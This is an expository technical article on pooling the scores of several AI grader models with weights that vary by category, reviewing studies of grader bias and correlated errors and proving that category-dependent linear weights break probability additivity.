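# Pooling the judgements of several AI graders with weights that differ by category: coherence and impossibility results

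## Graders, categories and the requirements on a pooled judgement

An AI grader is an AI model that scores or classifies the output of another AI system. Much of the literature calls it a "judge". Developers use graders because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, miss qualities such as coherence and completeness. Some evaluations use one grader and others use several. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) observed that several graders can cover more criteria than one but require more computation, and that researchers were still working out how to resolve disagreements between graders.

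Graders that assess the same output form a panel, and a rule combines their judgements into one pooled judgement. The simplest rule gives every grader the same weight. Another gives each grader more weight on the categories it handles well, so that a model with a good record on leaks of personal data counts for more on privacy and less on medicine. But categories overlap, and under this second rule the pooled judgements on overlapping categories can contradict one another.

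### Why evaluators use panels

Evaluators usually pool graders to reduce bias. Single graders tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers, and Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calls pooling the standard remedy. Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to remove. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, compared the rank each grader gave its own answer with the rank an outside panel gave the same answer. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than one percent of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. Neither the scoring rubric nor hiding the models' names did much to control the effect.

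If each model has its own bias, using a panel of different models should reduce the effect of each bias. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, applies this reasoning. It has three models from three developers grade every essay and takes the median of their scores, so that one unusually harsh or lenient grader cannot decide the mark.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five graders, each from a different model family, with the majority vote of all five. On a set of programming problems, the vote significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five graders. On a test of instruction-following, none of the individual reductions was significant.

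The evidence that pooling improves accuracy is weaker. *GPBam* cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine graders carried about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors coincide, and that the panel never beat its best member. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) likewise found no gain from pooling in a sample of 50 clinical items. The best single grader reached an agreement of 0.55 with the stricter clinician, and the best pooled rule, which required all four graders to agree, reached 0.56. The sample is small and the error margins are wide. This evidence suggests that a panel is more useful for guarding against a bad choice of grader than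 for outperforming the best one. An evaluator who knew the best grader in advance could often use it alone.

### Why one weight per grader looks too crude

However, the best grader depends on the question. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten graders with human scores on several tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary is grounded in its source text, but one of the weakest at judging whether it is complete. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of safety questions, found that graders' errors are spread unevenly across risk categories, which a single accuracy figure hides. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, also found that reliability depends on the metric, and criticised the habit of pooling all graders alike.

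Giving each grader a single weight can discard information about which categories it judges well. Suppose one grader is right on 90% of privacy questions and 60% of medical ones, and another has the reverse record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each is right 75% of the time. A scheme that weights graders by overall accuracy therefore gives them equal weight in both categories, even though the first is better on privacy and the second on medicine.

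Graders can differ for reasons other than skill. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five graders score 2,849 medical answers on seven dimensions of harm. Nemotron-30B's average privacy score was 2.33 times the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's averages were 0.40 times the panel's on informational harm and 1.52 times on psychological harm. These ratios compare graders with the panel, not with human labels, and privacy scores were so low throughout that the privacy ratio rests on few cases. The panel took the median, and privacy triggered only one "Critical" verdict. The median discarded useful warnings if Nemotron-30B is the better grader on privacy, but rightly limited its influence if it is oversensitive. Telling which is true requires trusted labels, so estimating category weights is a separate problem.

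### What a grader gives, and what a category is

A grader can return a numerical score, a yes/no verdict or a probability. A score rates the item being graded on a scale, such as the 1-to-5 scale that Li and colleagues used for summaries. A verdict accepts or rejects a claim, for instance that the answer breaches privacy. A probability expresses how likely the claim is to be true. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) computes one by taking the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible verdicts, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "yes" and 0.15 to "no", the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.75.

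Harm scores between 0 and 1 don't follow the rules of probability. When exactly one of several claims must be true, their probabilities sum to 1, but harm scores on seven dimensions can all be 0.9 or all be zero. Averaging scores also assumes that the distances between them are meaningful. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that an average needs an arithmetic scale, whereas a median needs only an order from low to high. On the 0-to-1 scale of *No-Harm-Jury*, OLMo-32B used only seven distinct values and put 98.5% of its scores on three of them, while Nemotron-30B used 28 values. Averaging their scores therefore combines something close to a three-way label with a much finer measurement.

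"Category" can mean a set of test items, such as all the medical prompts in a benchmark, or a claim about one output, such as "this answer breaches privacy". Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use both senses. Their questions come from three collections, which are categories in the first sense. The share of Critical answers was 2.9% on PubMedQA, 9.0% on MedMCQA and 13.4% on MedQA. Their seven dimensions of harm are claims about individual answers.

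Sets of items and claims overlap in different ways. Two sets overlap when they share items, and the pooled result for a set is a total or an average over many outputs. Two claims overlap when both can be true of the same output, or when one follows from the other. The Critical verdict in *No-Harm-Jury* is a claim of this kind. It applies when the median on any of the seven dimensions reaches 0.4, so it acts as an "any violation" category on top of the specific ones. The classical theorems concern claims, so averages over sets of items need separate treatment.

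### The category-weighted pool and a running example

Number the graders 1 to n, and let p_i(A) be the probability that grader i gives to claim A. The category-weighted pool is

P(A) = sum over i of w_i(A) p_i(A),

where the weights for each claim A are non-negative and sum to 1 over the graders. If every grader keeps one weight for all claims, so that w_i(A) = w_i, the formula becomes ordinary linear pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss the version with varying weights and give the natural argument for it: nobody is equally good at estimating everything, so each expert should count for more inside his or her own field. They also show that the formula can break the laws of probability.

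The running example is an AI system's answer that belongs to exactly one of three categories, according to its main fault: a privacy breach (V), harmful medical advice (M) or none (N). Grader 1 is better on privacy and grader 2 is better on medicine. A further category, "any violation", means "V or M", so it overlaps both specific faults.

| | Privacy breach (V) | Harmful medical advice (M) | No fault (N) | Any violation (V or M) |
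|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Grader 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the pooled probability of a privacy breach is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4, and the other entries are calculated the same way. The pooled figures for V, M and N sum to 1, and those for V and M sum to the figure for "any violation". However, equal weights ignore grader 1's better knowledge of privacy. A developer who holds back answers with a pooled privacy probability above 0.5 would release this one, although grader 1 puts the risk at 0.6.

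### What a pooling rule should satisfy

The theory of such rules developed in three fields. Statisticians studied opinion pooling, the merging of experts' probabilities; the weighted average goes back to Stone in 1961 and perhaps to Laplace. Economists contributed social choice theory, which asks how individual preferences can yield a collective one and is best known for Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Judgement aggregation, which pools yes/no verdicts, took its concern with consistency among linked propositions from logic. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, note that Arrow's theorem can be restated as a theorem about such verdicts. The fields share an axiomatic method, in which researchers write down what a good rule should do and then work out which rules, if any, do it. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, date this work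 for probabilities to at least the 1960s. Dietrich and List (2026) treat verdicts, numbers and probabilities in one framework, and mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application.

The first requirement is coherence. For probabilities, this means that no claim has a probability below 0, the claim "V or M or N" has probability 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B exclude each other (additivity). For yes/no verdicts, it means that the panel's answers can all be right together. For totals over test items, it means that the total over two sets with no item in common is the sum of their totals.

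A panel can be incoherent even when each of its graders is coherent. Suppose three graders judge the example, and one finds a privacy breach, one finds harmful medical advice and one finds no fault. The majority verdicts, each by two to one, are that there is no privacy breach and no harmful advice, but that there is a violation.

Event-wise independence requires the pooled judgement on a claim to depend only on the graders' judgements on that claim. Statisticians call a claim an "event". For each claim A there is a function D_A such that P(A) = D_A(p_1(A), ..., p_n(A)). If grader 2 shifts 0.1 from M to N and leaves V at 0.2, the pooled probability of V must not change. Despite its name, the requirement does not concern whether the graders' errors are correlated.

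Whether a panel should want event-wise independence is debatable. In their 2014 chapter, Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for it: it splits a large problem into small ones, and it stops anyone from changing the result on one claim by adding others to the agenda, the set of claims the panel must judge. Their counterexample is a compound claim such as "snow or wind", where they see no reason for the pooled probability to ignore what each expert thinks about snow and about wind separately. "Any violation" is also a compound claim. Under event-wise independence, its pooled probability cannot take into account that grader 1 mainly suspects a privacy breach and grader 2 mainly suspects bad medical advice.

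The category-weighted pool satisfies event-wise independence because only the graders' figures for A enter P(A). Its weights deliberately vary by category, so it violates a stronger condition, systematicity, which Martini and Sprenger describe as event-wise independence plus the use of the same criterion for every claim.

The unanimity principle requires a judgement shared by all graders to be the pooled judgement. Its modest form applies only when the graders agree on everything: if p_1 = ... = p_n = p, then P = p. Its stronger form applies claim by claim, so that if every grader gives A the probability x, then P(A) = x. Both graders in the example give 0.3 to "no fault", so the stronger form requires a pooled probability of 0.3. The modest form does not apply, because the graders disagree about V and M. The two forms are equivalent if the rule accepts all coherent inputs and satisfies event-wise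 independence. For any case in which all graders give A the probability x, there is a second case in which they give A the same probability and also agree on every other claim. The modest form requires P(A) = x in the second case. Under event-wise independence, P(A) depends only on the graders' probabilities for A, which are the same in both cases, so P(A) = x in the first case too.

That proviso is universal domain, the requirement that the rule deliver a result for every list (p_1, ..., p_n) drawn from 𝒫, the set of all coherent probability functions on the agenda. An evaluator cannot know beforehand how graders will disagree, so a rule that handles only some disagreements is of limited use. Universal domain does not cover individually incoherent graders, which are easy to produce. A model that answers a separate prompt for each fault might return 0.6 for V and 0.5 for M, although at most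 one can be the main fault. The example avoids this by assuming that each grader divides its probability among the three options in a single answer.

The last requirement is that no grader is a dictator, meaning a grader i whose judgement is always the pooled one, so that P(A) = p_i(A) for every claim A and every combination of judgements. Linear pooling has a dictator when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A grader that fixes the pooled judgement only on privacy has a narrower power, called an expert right. Dictatorship is less absurd for graders than for citizens, and Martini and Sprenger allow that it may be acceptable where accuracy is the goal and one member is by far the most competent. But it wastes the money spent on the other graders and defeats the purpose of a panel whose members excel at different things. Many theorems assume anonymity, a stronger condition under which swapping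 judgements between graders leaves the pooled judgement unchanged. Weighting graders by expertise violates anonymity, so the theorems that constrain category-dependent weights are those that assume only the absence of a dictator in its place.

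## How weights are set for each category, and what they gain

The category-weighted pool needs a weight w_i(A) for every grader i and category A. An evaluator usually derives these weights from a sample of outputs that people have already labelled. The graders judge the same sample, and in each category the evaluator gives larger weights to the graders whose judgements are closer to the human labels.

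### From labelled examples to weights

For scores, the evaluator subtracts the human score from the grader's score on every labelled item in category A. The average of these differences is the grader's bias, which shows whether it marks too generously or too harshly. The scatter of the errors around that average is the error variance, v_i(A). If the graders' errors are uncorrelated, the weighted average with the smallest error variance uses

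w_i(A) = (1/v_i(A)) / (sum over j of 1/v_j(A)).

Suppose that grader 1 has an error variance of 1 on privacy and grader 2 has one of 4. The inverses are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled score then has an error variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than grader 1's. An equal-weight average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using grader 1 alone. On medicine the variances might be reversed, and the weights would then be reversed too.

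Weighting cannot remove a bias that all graders share. If every grader marks half a point too low, every weighted average of their scores is also half a point too low. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three language-model graders all scored lower on average than human raters on six of seven test sets with graded scales. The evaluator can subtract each grader's bias before pooling, but when Li and colleagues tried to calibrate graders' scores, the correction sometimes brought them closer to the human scores and sometimes made the bias worse.

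Yes/no verdicts call for a different formula. Let a_i(A) be the probability that grader i is right in category A. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, set out the standard result for experts who err independently: the most accurate rule gives each expert the log odds of being right,

w_i(A) = log( a_i(A) / (1 − a_i(A)) ),

and adopts the verdict with the larger total weight. These weights need not sum to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes nothing. A grader that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so that its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

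In a panel of two, the grader with the larger weight always decides the verdict, so the rule amounts to using the better grader in each category. In larger panels the weaker graders can affect the result, but they don't always. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with five experts whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weights are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2, so the best expert outweighs the other four combined and decides every case. The panel is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under a simple majority vote. Optimal weights can therefore give one grader an expert right over a category even if nobody planned it.

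The same example shows that the weights don't need to be precise. Suppose that the person who sets them is right only 60% of the time and measures each expert by how often the two agree. The best expert now seems to be right 58% of the time, and the weights shrink to between 0.08 and 0.32. The four weaker experts can now outvote the best one if they all agree, yet the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. This is reassuring for an evaluator with imperfect human labels, but it also means that a lot of work on the weights may improve accuracy very little. Abramowitz and Mattei cite earlier simulations in which optimal weights did not do much better than equal ones, and the difference depended on how widely the experts' accuracies varied.

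### When graders make the same mistakes

Both formulas assume that the graders' errors are unrelated. For two graders whose errors have covariance c, the weight of grader 2 that minimises the error variance is

w_2 = (v_1 − c) / (v_1 + v_2 − 2c),

and grader 1 gets the rest. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are 1 and 2 in the example.

| Correlation of errors | Best weights | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Error variance with equal weights |
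|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 and −0.08 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.85 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker grader adds nothing to the pool, although its scores are informative on their own. Its best weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 1/2 here. Above that point the best weight is negative, because grader 2's scores contain the shared error in a magnified form, and subtracting a small fraction of them cancels part of it. The category-weighted pool allows only non-negative weights, because negative ones can produce probabilities below 0. At a correlation of about 0.6, for example, if grader 1 gave a claim probability 0 and grader 2 gave it 1, the pooled probability would be −0.08. Setting the weight to zero instead raises the error variance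 only from 0.98 to 1.

An evaluator who ignores the correlation and keeps the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 does worse than one who uses grader 1 alone. AI graders' errors are often strongly correlated. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six graders. If two graders' errors correlate that strongly, the weaker grader should get a positive weight only if its error variance is less than about 1.65 times that of the better one.

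Correcting for correlation between graders requires an estimate for every pair, or 36 estimates for a panel of nine. If the correlations differ between categories, each category requires its own set of estimates. A later section covers full statistical models of shared errors.

### What fine categories cost in labels

Narrow categories describe a grader's strengths more exactly, but they leave fewer labels for estimating each accuracy. If a grader's true accuracy in a category is 0.8, its measured accuracy on n items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 50 labels this is about 0.057, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between 0.69 and 0.91. The corresponding log-odds weights run from 0.8 to 2.3. If two graders err independently and have true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, their measured accuracies on 50 labels will be in the wrong order about one time in eight.

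Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 400 labels per category, or 4,000 for ten categories that share no items. Each human label can be used to assess every grader, so the number of labels needed depends on the number of categories, not the number of graders. Rare faults require more labels. If 3% of outputs breach privacy, an evaluator must label about 1,700 randomly chosen outputs to find 50 breaches. Accuracy is a poor guide in such a category, since a grader that never reports a breach is right 97% of the time. Measuring missed breaches and false alarms separately solves that problem but doubles the number of error rates to estimate.

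Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested how complicated a pooling rule a given number of labels can support. They used seven graders on four datasets of human judgements, and fitted each rule with between 20 and 800 labels. They compared simple rules, such as averages, log-odds weights and regression weights, with a table that lists combinations of the graders' answers and the average human label for each. A table can capture interactions, for instance that one grader is reliable only when another disagrees with it. But seven graders with three possible answers each have 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, most of which will not appear in a small sample.

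The simple rules had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on an interaction among six graders. Its mean squared error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the labels came to cover all the combinations. Each category needs its own fit, so dividing the labels among many categories favours the simple rules.

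Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing labels roughly 1:2:1 between choosing the graders, fitting the rule and checking the result, so only about 100 of 200 labels in a category would go into the weights. Small samples produce extreme weights. A grader that gets ten items out of ten right has a measured accuracy of 1 and an infinite log-odds weight. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues smooth the accuracies and keep them between 0.05 and 0.95. The usual smoothing adds one right and one wrong answer, which turns ten out of ten into 11/12 and gives a weight of 2.4.

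A further safeguard is to shrink each category's weights towards a common set estimated from all the labels. Write ŵ_i(A) for the weight that the category's own labels suggest and w_i for the common weight, with each set scaled to sum to 1. The shrunk weight is

w_i(A) = λ_A ŵ_i(A) + (1 − λ_A) w_i, where λ_A = n_A / (n_A + m).

n_A is the number of labels in the category, and m is the number of category labels at which the two sources count equally. If the graders' skills hardly vary between categories, m should be large. It should roughly equal the variance of a single right-or-wrong result divided by the true variance of a grader's accuracy across categories. If accuracies are near 0.8 and vary across categories with a standard deviation of 0.05, m = 0.16/0.0025 = 64.

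With 50 labels, λ_A is then 0.44. If the weights estimated from the category's labels are 0.8 and 0.2, and the common weights are equal, the shrunk weights are 0.63 and 0.37. With 500 labels, they would be 0.77 and 0.23. If λ_A is 0 in every category, the scheme is ordinary linear pooling.

### Systems that weight each item separately

Some systems go further and set new weights for each output, on the assumption that a grader's reliability depends on features of the text, such as its length, that a category label does not capture.

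Jury-on-Demand, Li and colleagues' system, predicts each grader's reliability from the text. They trained a classifier for every combination of grader, task and criterion to predict whether the grader's score would be close to the human score. Its inputs include the text's length, readability and a numerical summary of its meaning. For each new item, the system selects the K graders with the highest predicted reliabilities r_i and weights each by r_i divided by the sum of the selected graders' reliabilities. If three selected graders have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

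Li and colleagues used existing human-labelled data for two tasks, summarisation and answering questions from retrieved documents, with three criteria for each. They trained on 60% of the items, tuned on 20% and tested on 20%, repeating this for ten random splits. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the system and the human raters order the items identically. Jury-on-Demand had the highest average tau in all six combinations of task and criterion.

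Jury-on-Demand reached 0.68 on whether answers to questions are grounded in the retrieved documents. An equal-weight average of all ten graders reached 0.58, the best single grader 0.63, and fixed weights from a regression on human scores 0.65. Those fixed weights apply to one task and one criterion, so they are effectively category weights, and they account for 0.07 of the 0.10 gain over equal weights. On completeness, however, the regression weights did slightly worse than equal weights on each of three datasets. Jury-on-Demand led on all three, but on one it beat the best single grader by only 0.44 to 0.43.

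When Li and colleagues left some subject areas out of the training data, the learned patterns only partly carried over to those areas. A new category may therefore need its own labels, even though the weights vary with the text.

JudgeMoE instead bases the weights on the graders' uncertainty. Each grader returns a probability for every possible score, and a small neural network uses these distributions to set the weights for that item. If two graders both give 4 the highest probability, but one is nearly certain and the other also gives substantial probability to 3 and 5, the network can weight them differently. The system then combines the distributions with a weighted geometric mean and takes the expected score.

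Liu and colleagues tested JudgeMoE with six small open models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, in ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.383 for JudgeMoE and 0.304 for the same kind of pool with equal weights, a statistically significant gain. Fixed weights that accounted for the graders' correlated errors reached 0.341, as did the best single grader for each combination. JudgeMoE's lead over these two baselines was not significant. After Liu and colleagues added six more combinations, the lead over the best single grader became significant, at 0.039, but the lead over the fixed weights fell to 0.025 and was still not significant.

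Adding a grader can also make a panel worse, even when the weights are learned. On one translation benchmark, COMET, a specialised metric, reached a correlation of 0.43 on its own. When Liu and colleagues added it to a panel of three language models, JudgeMoE's correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.16. They recommend using labelled validation data to choose between learned weights, fixed weights, a smaller panel and a single grader.

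A third approach sets weights from descriptions of the graders, without using labels. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 play five user personas, who rated screenshots of AI-generated interfaces. After a round of discussion, they weighted each persona's rating in proportion to 1 + 0.5e + 0.5r, where e is the persona's expertise and r is how well it represents the likely users of that type of interface. Both e and r lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most twice the smallest. A persona's weight varies with the type of interface, such as a dashboard or a shop, but is the same for all five rating criteria.

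Wu and colleagues compared the panel with human ratings of 7,000 screenshots, with five ratings per screenshot. The correlation was 0.922, against 0.716 for a single rating by the same model and 0.789 for an average over five differently worded prompts. Little of this gain can come from the weights, because removing both the weighting and the discussion lowered the correlation only to 0.891. Wu and colleagues did not test the two separately. Most of the gain came from the personas, especially from giving each one a record of earlier answers to stay consistent with.

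Weights for representativeness, unlike those based on error, make the pooled score reflect the intended users, who may disagree without any of them being wrong. Wu and colleagues compared how personas with high and low technical literacy ranked 14 interface-generating models. The two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.85 overall, but only 0.70 on how much control the interface gives the user. The choice of weights therefore partly determines whose opinion the pooled score reflects on that criterion.

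### Where weighting has gained little

The strongest evidence against elaborate weighting comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It estimates how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main dataset, graders decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, for 1,000 pairs. There φ was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The estimate stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 on two similar datasets and on a test that involved choosing the better of two answers.

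The study then tested how much accuracy better weights could recover. If the graders' errors had been independent given each item's difficulty, a majority vote would have been right 94% of the time on the main dataset, but it was right 72% of the time. Weighting each grader by its accuracy against the human labels raised this to 72.2%, closing less than 1% of the gap, and changed nothing on the other three datasets. The best stable result closed about 11% of the gap on one dataset. It came from a method that estimates the graders' error rates without human labels, but that method did worse than a majority vote on the main dataset. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

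Weighting did so little partly because the graders were similarly accurate, ranging from 64% to 72% on the main dataset. The four most accurate graders have a combined weight of 2.78, against 3.30 for the other five, so accuracy weights can't overturn even a five-to-four majority. They can only break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. Log-odds weights are slightly more spread out, but they could reverse a five-to-four vote only when the four best graders all disagreed with the other five, and then by a tiny margin.

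Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar limit when graders apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. They compared three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers instead of text. They used 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. Taking the median of several graders' verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate single grader.

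Graders with different designs tended to make the same mistakes. In a sample of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. The figure for the Decider was 86%, against an expected 48%. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a rule that uses a decision model's verdict when that model is confident and a language model's otherwise, which gives one grader all the weight on each item. With fast, low-priced language models as the second grader, the rule gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even though they chose the confidence threshold on the same data they used to test it.

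A grader's errors also depend on whose output it is grading. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had graders from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers from those families in 9,312 trials. No grader judged its own answers. To separate bias from answer quality, they compared different graders' support for the same answers. The Yi grader, for example, gave Yi's answers 49.7% support on average, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers mixes bias with quality, because good answers deserve more support. That comparison made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased.

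Measured this way, every family favoured its own, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. Category weights can increase the effect of this preference on the pooled result. If one of four graders favours its own family by 6.7 points and the other three are neutral, the pooled result shifts by about 1.7 points when that grader's weight is 0.25, and by about 5.4 when it is 0.8. Weights estimated on a mixture of models' outputs do not reveal the problem. An evaluator could measure errors separately for each family of graded model, but would then need labels for each family in each category. Excluding graders from the same family as the system under test requires fewer labels, but may remove the best grader for the category.

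### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Equal weights are easy to beat when a panel contains weak graders. Liu and colleagues found a clear gain over equal weights, but only an uncertain one over fixed weights that allow for correlated errors. In Li and colleagues' groundedness test, the gain was 0.10 over equal weights but only 0.03 over regression weights. On completeness, however, the regression weights were easier to beat. On the main dataset of the nine-grader study, the graders were about equally good, so accuracy weights stayed close to equal weights and could make little difference.

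The gain from better weights also depends on how it is measured. Rank correlation responds to any small change in an averaged score, but the accuracy of a majority vote changes only when the weights reverse a verdict. Better weights can therefore improve the ordering of outputs while leaving almost every yes/no decision unchanged.

The sceptical studies also contain evidence for treating categories differently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single grader beat the majority vote by 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points on three of the four datasets, and Qwen3-32B was the best on one dataset while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on another. Rao and Callison-Burch found a sharper reversal. On learner essays, the Decider matched the human score more often than the best language model did (47% against 30%), but on whole dialogues it matched less often (41% against 57%). Picking the best grader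 for each category would have helped in both studies. This is the extreme form of category weighting, with a weight of 1 for one grader and 0 for the rest, and it needs enough labels to identify the best grader.

Jury-on-Demand beat the best single grader in all six of its tests, while the nine-grader panel and Rao and Callison-Burch's medians did not do so consistently or significantly. The difference may come from Jury-on-Demand's choice of graders for each item, its large amount of labelled data from the same collections as the test items, or the tasks. None of these studies compared common weights, category weights and item weights using the same panel and held-out items, so the separate contribution of category weights is unknown. An evaluator can run that comparison on any panel by applying each weighting rule to the graders' stored outputs, and the only extra cost is for human labels.

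## Why category-dependent weights break the probability laws

When categories are claims about one output, category-dependent weights can produce pooled probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose that the developer in the running example gives grader 1 a weight of 0.9 on privacy and grader 2 a weight of 0.9 on medicine, with 0.1 for the other grader in each case. The pooled probabilities are

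P(V) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(M) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46.

An answer has at most one main fault, so the probability of "any violation" should be the sum of these two figures. But the sum is 1.02, which exceeds 1 and so cannot be a probability. Both graders gave "any violation" a probability of 0.7, so its pooled probability is 0.7 whatever weights the developer chooses.

The contradiction can change a decision. If the developer holds back answers whose probability of a violation is above 0.8, this answer passes on the pooled figure for "any violation" but fails on the sum of the two specific figures. Someone who bet at the pooled probabilities would also lose money in every case. They would pay 0.56 for a ticket worth 1 if there is a privacy breach and 0.46 for a ticket worth 1 if there is harmful advice, and would sell for 0.70 a ticket worth 1 if there is any violation.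 The payouts always cancel, so they would lose 0.32.

When two graders give "any violation" the same probability, as they do here, the excess equals the difference between grader 1's weights on V and M multiplied by the difference between the graders' probabilities for V, which is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. More moderate weights reduce the excess but don't remove it. If each specialist has a weight of 0.63 in its own category and 0.37 in the other, the excess is about 0.10.

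The pooled probabilities can also sum to too little. If the two graders swapped their judgements, each would give a lower probability to a violation in its own speciality than the other grader would. The pooled probabilities would be 0.24 for V and 0.14 for M, which sum to only 0.38, although both graders would still put "any violation" at 0.7.

### Why every claim needs the same weights

If there are at least three possible outcomes and the panel judges every claim about them, any difference in weights between claims leads to a contradiction for some combination of judgements. The proof requires only additivity, universal domain and the formula for the category-weighted pool.

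Take two claims A and B that exclude each other and leave at least one further possibility open. Choose any grader i. Let grader i give A a probability of 1, and let every other grader give a probability of 1 to an outcome outside both A and B. Then

P(A) = w_i(A), P(B) = 0, and P(A or B) = w_i(A or B).

Additivity requires P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), so w_i(A or B) = w_i(A). If grader i instead gives B a probability of 1, and the other graders' probabilities stay the same, the same calculation gives w_i(A or B) = w_i(B). Grader i must therefore have the same weight on A, B and "A or B". In the running example, grader 1's weight on "any violation" would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1.

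We can extend the result to all other claims by first applying it to single outcomes. Any two outcomes exclude each other, and if there are at least three outcomes, the two don't cover every possibility. Grader i therefore has the same weight, w_i, on each outcome. Next, take a claim C that covers several outcomes but not all of them. Let A be one of the outcomes in C, and let B be the claim that one of the others in C occurs. A and B exclude each other and don't cover the outcomes outside C, so w_i(C) = w_i(A) = w_i.

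Only the certain claim and the impossible claim remain. Every grader gives them probabilities of 1 and 0, so the weights on them make no difference. Each grader therefore has one weight for all claims, and the rule is ordinary linear pooling.

Linear pooling satisfies additivity. Each grader's own probabilities satisfy p_i(A or B) = p_i(A) + p_i(B), and the equation still holds after we multiply both sides by w_i and sum over the graders.

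Graders rarely give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, but the result holds without them. Suppose that the pooled probabilities are coherent for some answer, and that grader i then moves 0.01 of its probability to A from an outcome outside A and B. The pooled P(A) rises by 0.01 × w_i(A), P(A or B) rises by 0.01 × w_i(A or B), and P(B) stays the same. The pooled probabilities remain additive only if the two increases are equal, which requires w_i(A) = w_i(A or B). If these weights differ, even this small change in one judgement makes the pooled probabilities incoherent.

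### When different weights are safe

With only two outcomes, A and "not A", the proof shows only that each grader must have the same weight for a claim and its negation. Let grader i give A a probability of 1 and let the others give it 0. Then P(A) = w_i(A) and P(not A) = 1 − w_i(not A), and these sum to 1 only if w_i(A) = w_i(not A). This condition does not restrict the weights for an unconnected question.

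Suppose an answer can have both faults, and the panel treats V and M as two separate yes/no questions. All four combinations of yes and no are then possible, so the pooled figures of 0.56 and 0.46 no longer contradict each other. They imply that the probability of both faults is between 0.02 and 0.46, and the panel doesn't have to say where in that range it lies. The developer can keep a different specialist for each question.

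Adding "any violation" to the agenda removes this freedom. A privacy breach (V) is a violation, so P(V) cannot exceed P(any violation). Suppose grader i is certain of V and the others are certain there is no violation. The pooled probabilities of V and of any violation are then w_i(V) and w_i(any violation), so the first weight cannot exceed the second. This holds for every grader, and both sets of weights sum to 1, so the two sets must be identical. The same argument applies to M, so all categories under a summary category must use the same weights.

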